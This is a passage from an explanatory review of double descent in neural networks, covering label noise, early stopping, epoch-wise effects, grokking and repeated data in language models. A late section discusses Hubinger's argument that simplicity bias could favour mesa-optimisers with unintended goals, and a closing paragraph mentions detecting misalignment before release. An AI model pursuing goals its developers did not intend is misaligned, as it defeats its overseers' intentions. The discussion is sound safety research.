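Nakkiran and colleagues call this hypothesis informal. They had no principled way to choose ε and used 0.1. They could not define "sufficiently", and they did not fully understand what sets the width of the critical interval around n. The hypothesis therefore indicates where a peak might occur but not how high it should be, and an experiment without a peak does not refute it. Allerbo and Schön add that the measure is often impossible to calculate, especially for overparameterised models.

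The main experiment used ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. Nakkiran and colleagues gave 15% of the training images a wrong label chosen at random. They trained networks of many widths, up to the standard 64 channels in the first layer, for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak where the networks could barely fit the data, and fell again. The optimiser, training time and starting scheme were the same at every width, so there was no visible switch like the one from leaves to trees. But as the regression example shows, a switch can also be hidden in the rule that selects a solution.

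Randomly cropping and flipping the training images makes them harder to fit, and it also shifted the peak towards larger networks, as the hypothesis predicts. Nakkiran and colleagues found similar peaks in five-layer convolutional networks and in Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. They applied the same measure to training time, which can also produce double descent.

### When more data makes a model worse

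If test error peaks where effective model complexity matches the number of training samples, n, adding data can move a model onto the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this with Transformers that translated German into English, using 4,000 and 18,000 training samples and no added label noise. The larger training set generally lowered test loss, but it also moved the peak to larger models, because fitting more sentences takes a larger model. At some intermediate sizes, this shift outweighed the improvement, and models trained on 4.5 times as much data had higher test loss.

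In the image experiments, the two effects often cancelled. Over a range of sizes, convolutional networks trained to completion did no better with four times as many CIFAR-10 images. Networks well below or well above the critical size did improve with the extra images.

### What label noise does

Label noise moves the peak in test error toward larger networks. Random label errors follow no pattern a network can learn, so it needs extra capacity to fit them and bring its training error to zero. Complexity measures that ignore the actual labels, such as Rademacher complexity, cannot account for this shift.

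Noise also makes the peak higher. OpenAI, where Nakkiran did part of the work as an intern, applies the explanation for linear models to deep networks in its summary of the experiments. According to the summary, a network at the threshold can fit the training data in effectively only one way, and wrong labels ruin that fit, whereas a larger network has many possible fits, some of them good. The summary does not explain why training finds a good one, and the researchers did not prove the explanation for deep networks.

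Test error can peak near the threshold even without added label noise. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, both ResNet18s and five-layer networks had a peak with the original labels. On CIFAR-10, test error only plateaued near the threshold with the original labels, and the plateau grew into a peak as the experimenters added noise.

Nakkiran and colleagues regard label noise as a stand-in for misspecification, a mismatch between the true pattern and what the model can represent. They support this with a thought experiment. Suppose a fixed rule changes some of the labels but is too intricate for the networks to distinguish its effects from chance. An ideal classifier would know the rule and lose no accuracy, but the networks would show the same double descent as if the changes were random. On this view, double descent depends on how hard the labels are for the model, and CIFAR-100 may be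 hard enough without added noise.

Direct measurements of bias and variance help explain why the peak is often missing without noise. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) reports that both can fall as networks widen. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) instead reports that variance rose and then fell, but that test error usually fell throughout because bias was larger than variance.

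### Early stopping

As in Spigler and colleagues' networks, most of these peaks disappear when training stops at the lowest test error. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this fits their hypothesis, because a network that stops training before it has fitted the data never reaches the critical region. They also never saw more data worsen test performance under optimal early stopping, though they knew of no reason why it could not.

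Early stopping usually prevents double descent, but they report one exception. ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-100 without added label noise still showed double descent across model sizes, even when they stopped training each network at its best point. Their argument about early stopping does not explain this case, and they left it as an open question.

### Averaging several networks

In the forest experiment, the second descent came from averaging trees, which suggests that averaging might also remove the peak in networks. Nakkiran and colleagues trained five ResNet18s, each with its own random label errors, and combined their predictions for each image by vote. Voting reduced test error most near the threshold, as one would expect if networks there make large errors that differ between networks.

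Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, isolated this effect by replacing every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one. The images then carry no information about the labels, so the best possible prediction gives each class a probability of 1/10. Cheng and Spiegel measured cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability assigned to the correct label). The best possible prediction has a cross-entropy of log 10, or about 2.30 nats.

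Near the threshold, at a width of 14, single networks had an average test loss of 8.66 nats, equivalent to giving the correct label a probability of about 1 in 5,800. An averaged ensemble at the same width had a loss of 2.30 nats, almost exactly that of a uniform guess.

The peak in this experiment comes mainly from choosing a single network that fits the noise and makes confident predictions from it. The peak cannot come from networks being too small to represent the truth, because any of them can give the uniform answer if the weights and biases in its last layer are zero. Noise alone is enough to cause a peak, though misspecification may cause one in other settings.

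However, the ensemble consisted of different networks from those that had performed badly alone. Cheng and Spiegel produced its members with a method that samples many plausible networks instead of seeking the single best fit. The method adds random noise to each training step and includes a prior favouring small weights. This prior acts as a form of regularisation, so the gap of 6.36 nats combines its effect with that of averaging.

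Averaging 16 ordinarily trained networks on random labels shrank the peak but did not remove it. With 20% label noise, the classification error from averaging 32 or more such networks fell steadily as width increased.

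## Experiments that follow training and look inside networks

Double descent can also occur while a single network trains. Nakkiran and colleagues showed this by measuring the test error of ResNet18s of many widths, trained for up to 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. The smallest networks never fitted the training data, and their test error fell steadily. Medium-sized networks could only just fit the data by the end of training, and their test error fell and then rose, so it was best to stop them early. In the largest networks, test error fell, rose until the network had nearly fitted the data, and then fell again.

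*Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) credits Baldi and Chauvin with observing this epoch-wise double descent in 1991, although Nakkiran and colleagues believed their finding was new. Nakkiran's group explained it with effective model complexity, which rises with training time, so a large network crosses the interpolation threshold partway through training. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) supports the link with the threshold. Among convolutional networks trained with the same level of label noise, only those wide enough to interpolate had a second descent. The sensitivity of their outputs to small input changes rose and fell along with test error.

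However, a peak in test error across model sizes does not guarantee one over training time. Without added label noise, Nakkiran and colleagues found a peak across sizes for their CIFAR-100 networks and translation Transformers, but no epoch-wise double descent in any setting where they looked for it. The complexity hypothesis allows for this difference but does not explain it.

### Fast and slow features

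Several researchers instead attribute the second descent to differences in learning speed. In linear regression, the error from each direction in the data falls and then rises during training, so each direction has its own best stopping time. If the model learns some directions much faster than others, these U-shaped curves can add up to a curve with two minima.

A made-up example shows how. Suppose a model learns two equally useful features, one 100 times faster than the other. At time t, let u = e^(−t) be the share of the fast feature still to be learned, and v = e^(−t/100) the share of the slow one. Let the test error be

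E(t) = u² + 0.5(1 − u)² + v² + 0.1(1 − v)²

The terms u² and v² measure the signal the model has not yet learned. The other two measure the noise it has fitted, which is larger in the fast feature. The error starts at 2 and falls to about 1.31 at t = 1.1 as the model learns the fast feature. By t = 4 it has risen to about 1.41, because the model has fitted the fast feature's noise but learned only 4% of the slow feature. It then falls to 0.59 at t = 240.

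In this example, the second descent comes entirely from the slow feature. The model's early overfitting persists, and the fast feature still contributes an error of 0.5 at the end.

In *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, Heckel and Yilmaz (2020) proved that test error in linear regression with many more examples than features is very close to a sum of U-shaped curves. In their example, two features carry the same amount of signal, but the model learns one about 44 times faster. Epoch-wise double descent can therefore occur without overparameterisation. They also measured variance in a five-layer image network and found that it kept rising during training. As model size increases, by contrast, variance typically falls again after the peak.

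Their theory for neural networks is weaker. It gives an upper bound on the test error of a two-layer network, and a bound made of several U-shaped curves does not prove that the error itself has that shape. The proof also requires the network's width to grow at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of examples.

Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, used methods from statistical physics to derive formulas for a linear model with one strong and one weak group of features. They write the test error as

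½(1 + Q − 2R)

where R measures how well the learned weights align with the true ones, and Q measures the size of the learned weights. Learning the strong features first raises R. Further training raises Q, and with it the error, until the weak features raise R again. If the weak features are so slow that the model practically never learns them, only the ordinary U remains.

The theory also matched the effect of weight decay in a ResNet18 trained with 15% label noise. Strong weight decay prevented overfitting, a medium amount produced a U-shaped test error curve, and a small amount produced double descent. The match is only qualitative, since the theory describes squared error in a linear model and the experiment measured classification error in a deep network.

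### How much noise it takes

The slow features must also be fairly free of noise, or learning them would not reduce the test error. Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, built this into a linear model by adding label noise only along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Their model has two noise thresholds. Double descent appears only above the lower one, and above the upper one the second descent does not get as low as the first.

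The made-up example behaves the same way when the fast feature's noise coefficient changes. Lowering the coefficient from 0.5 to 0.1 removes the rise in error between the two stages of learning. With a coefficient of 2, the error falls to 1.66 at the first minimum but only to 2.09 at the second.

Stephenson and Lee found a similar pattern in ResNet18s of standard width. Epoch-wise double descent did not appear below 2.5% label noise. Between 2.5% and 5%, test error was lowest at the end of training, whereas at 10% it was lowest at the first minimum. Nakkiran and colleagues saw some networks end training with test error below the first minimum even at 10% label noise, so these limits depend on the training set-up.

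### Removing the peak by changing learning speeds

If the peak comes from a mismatch in timing, changing the learning speeds should remove it. In the example, speeding up the slow feature so that both features reach their best point at t = 1.1 leaves a single minimum, with an error of 0.42 instead of 0.59.

Heckel and Yilmaz trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. Their analysis suggested that its last layer learned much faster than its convolutional layers. When they reduced the size of the last layer's training steps, the peak in test error disappeared, and the lowest test error reached during training fell. Slowing the later half of the layers also removed the peak in a ResNet18.

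Stephenson and Lee removed the peak in two other ways. They first kept only the 100 strongest patterns of variation in the training images, which accounted for 90% of the variance. The second descent disappeared, but the networks predicted worse, as expected if the deleted patterns were slow to learn but useful. Then, with the original images, they replaced the last layer's weights at each stage of training with an approximate formula for the weights it would eventually reach. This removed the peak at every noise level up to 40% and gave a lower test error than standard training whenever there was noise.

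The two groups disagree about the last layer. Heckel and Yilmaz slowed it down because they thought it learned too quickly, while Stephenson and Lee moved it straight to its final state because they thought it was still learning late in training. Both changes worked, so the experiments show that timing matters but not which part of the network learns slowly. Stephenson and Lee go too far in calling their result a counterexample to the complexity hypothesis, because the hypothesis does not require a peak.

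### The representation and the classifier

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, studied the last layer separately from the rest of the network. The earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the last layer turns this into a score for each class. The researchers used three main measures:

- **Probe accuracy** is the accuracy of a new linear classifier trained on the representation. If it exceeds the network's own accuracy, the network's last layer is a poor match for the representation.
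- **Critical dimension** is roughly the smallest number of dimensions onto which one can randomly project the representation and still have an even chance of separating the classes with linear boundaries. A lower value means that the classes are easier to separate.
- **Alignment** is how closely similarities between representations match similarities between labels. It indicates which labels the last layer's updates favour.

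In their label-noise example, the representation deteriorated while test accuracy fell. Probe accuracy stopped improving, critical dimension rose and alignment fell. When test accuracy recovered, alignment was higher for the noisy labels than for the clean ones, which suggests that noisy labels then dominated the last layer's updates. When the researchers removed the label noise, both the double descent and these warning signs disappeared.

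Chou and colleagues conclude that this kind of double descent results from an unusual training recipe. But the two stages they describe do not explain why test error falls again. If noisy labels dominate the last layer's updates, something else must be improving predictions on new images.

In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% label noise. For about the first 100 epochs, the largest network learned only the clean labels. It then began to fit the noisy ones, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000, when the second descent began. By the end of training, it fitted both sets of labels well and still predicted well, which the researchers call benign overfitting.

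Kubo and colleagues compared the network's average internal signals for correctly and incorrectly labelled training images of the same class. The two averages grew apart during training, especially in the later layers. New images that the network classified correctly produced signals like those of the correctly labelled training images. Kubo and colleagues propose that the network handles the general pattern and the exceptions along separate paths, so that fitting the exceptions does less harm to its predictions on new images.

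Separating the signals is not enough to produce a second descent, because the middle-sized network separated them about as well and never had one, even after a million epochs. In the largest network, one neuron in an early layer became far more active than the others at about the time test loss began to fall. The researchers think this neuron helps compress the general pattern, but the evidence is mainly the timing.

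The two 2026 studies agree that noisy labels strongly affect the later layers of the network, but differ on whether the internal changes are harmful. They may disagree partly because they measured different things. Moving mislabelled images away from the rest of their class could look like deterioration on one measure and useful separation on another. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues, 2025) compared fully trained networks of different sizes. In large networks, moderate label noise barely changed the hidden representations, and most of the damage was in the last layer. Any deterioration during training may therefore be temporary or depend on the set-up.

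Networks do not always learn clean labels first. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113 (keeping only the remainder after division by 113). These networks memorised noisy labels slightly earlier than clean ones, as did a small network trained on handwritten digits. Liu and Lu used the whole training set for every update, whereas Kubo and colleagues used batches of 512 images, which may explain why their results differ.

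A network trained on addition with 80% label noise still learned the correct rule, although fitting the noise hid it. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, test accuracy became nearly perfect.

### How grokking compares

Modular arithmetic is also the standard setting for grokking, in which test performance improves long after a network has fitted its training data. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, proposed that both phenomena arise because networks learn different patterns at different speeds. In their account of double descent, quickly learned rules of thumb work fairly well on new data, memorisation then makes predictions worse, and more general patterns, which are learned more slowly, improve them again. In grokking, the early rules of thumb are almost useless, so there is no visible first descent, and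 the slowly learned pattern predicts perfectly. They also found a small double descent in a grokking run on modular division, clearer in the loss than in accuracy.

*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) found another similarity. In both phenomena, the late improvement came as the effective number of parameters on training inputs diverged from the number on test inputs.

Measurements by Chou and colleagues distinguish grokking from double descent more clearly. Both involve learning at two speeds, but the representation changes differently. In grokking on three algorithmic tasks, the representation improved throughout training, and roughly 20% to 80% of the fall in critical dimension on training data came before test accuracy rose sharply. The last layer fitted the training examples before the representation was good enough for new ones. In their double descent example, the representation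 first got worse, and the effect depended on label noise, which the grokking tasks did not have.

Chou and colleagues re-examined a reported case of grokking on handwritten digits and found that the network's representation deteriorated there too. The network finished with about 80% test accuracy, while a support vector machine can reach nearly 98%. They attributed the delay in generalization to large starting weights and a small training set. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking can occur in ridge regression, so the delay does not require a network that learns its own features.

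It is also uncertain how much grokking matters in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that grokking is mostly limited to small algorithmic datasets and that attempts to find its standard form in realistic settings have failed. However, Kubo and colleagues cite a report of grokking in the pre-training of large language models.

### From storing examples to storing features

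In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) studied memorisation in a small network. Each input had 10,000 features, almost all zero. The network had to compress each input into two numbers, which can be plotted, and then reconstruct the input from them. It could do this only through superposition, which means representing more things than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

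The researchers varied the number of training examples. With very few, each example had its own direction in the network and these directions formed a regular polygon, while the features had no clear arrangement. With a large dataset, a few features had evenly spaced directions, and individual examples no longer did. Test loss peaked at intermediate dataset sizes, where the network stored neither examples nor features cleanly.

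This shows how more data can temporarily make a model worse. A network that has been storing individual examples runs out of capacity before it has enough data to learn general features. But the toy network had no labels to predict, so its peak may have a different cause from the peaks in image classifiers.

### Repeated text in language models

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at Anthropic found a related effect in language models. They trained models on text that mostly appeared once, with a small part repeated many times. In one case, repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model with 800 million parameters perform only as well as one with 400 million, although the other 90% of the training text was still unique.

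At some rates of repetition, test loss rose partway through training and then fell again. The researchers suspected that the damage was greatest at intermediate rates, where the model could memorise the repeated text but needed much of its capacity to do so. Repetition especially harmed the model's ability to copy text and its induction heads, which are internal components that continue a sequence the model has seen earlier in the same passage. This is consistent with the toy model, in which memorised examples displace general features.

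The result shows that double descent can occur in a language model that does not fit all its training data. How common the effect is in current training is unclear from this result, because the researchers repeated the text on purpose and 800 million parameters is small by current standards. A model that sees nearly all its text only once has much less opportunity to memorise it.

### What Hubinger concluded for AI alignment

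Evan Hubinger's *Inductive biases stick around* (2019) draws a lesson from double descent for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It argues that a training method's inductive biases, its preferences among possible solutions, do not matter less as models and datasets grow, because once models fit the training data perfectly, any further improvement from size must come from those preferences.

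He also argued that if training favours simple solutions, larger models that fit the data are in a meaningful sense simpler than smaller ones. This concerned him because he regarded mesa-optimisers, trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some goal, as simple, compressed policies. A continuing bias towards simplicity might therefore favour them, possibly with goals their developers did not intend.

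Commenters on the post raised several objections:

- A commenter called samsamoa pointed out that early stopping removes the peak and that practitioners use it in all realistic settings. Hubinger agreed that it would remove the peak, but maintained that bigger models still have better inductive biases.
- Rohin Shah accepted that double descent occurs in some situations but doubted that it occurs in most realistic ones. He also expected powerful AI systems to have far too few parameters to fit all their data, so what happens past the threshold would not apply to them.
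- John Maxwell objected that "simple" can mean either smooth or possible to describe briefly. Penalising large weights makes a function smoother without shortening its description. The argument about mesa-optimisers needs short descriptions, whereas training may only favour smoothness.

Hubinger's basic claim holds up well for models that fit their training data exactly, as the role of the minimum-norm solution in linear regression shows. Maxwell's objection seriously weakens the inference from that claim to mesa-optimisers, because none of the double descent experiments shows that larger networks have shorter descriptions, let alone that they search for ways to achieve goals.

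### Forecasting from smaller or shorter runs

Epoch-wise double descent makes short training runs an unreliable guide to long ones. Stephenson and Lee point out that early stopping after a few epochs without improvement would usually find only the first minimum. The early error curve may not contain enough information to predict the final error. In the made-up example, if the model could never learn the slow feature, the error at t = 4 would be 1.48 instead of 1.41, but the final error would be 1.5 instead of about 0.6.

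Results from small models can be similarly misleading. In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiment, a small network improved steadily with longer training, while a medium-sized one got worse and a large one got worse and then recovered. Forecasters could not have predicted this from the small network alone. If Hubinger is right about inductive biases, the problem extends beyond test error, because training selects a different solution at each size, and two models that fit the same data may therefore behave differently on new inputs. Forecasters therefore need runs on both sides of the interpolation threshold, or evidence that the larger model will stay on the same side as the smaller ones.

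Measurements inside the network might give earlier warning. Chou and colleagues found that their measures often behaved similarly on training and test data. They suggest using the measures to monitor training and perhaps to detect misalignment before a system is released. They have tested the measures on small image and algorithmic tasks, but not yet for that purpose.
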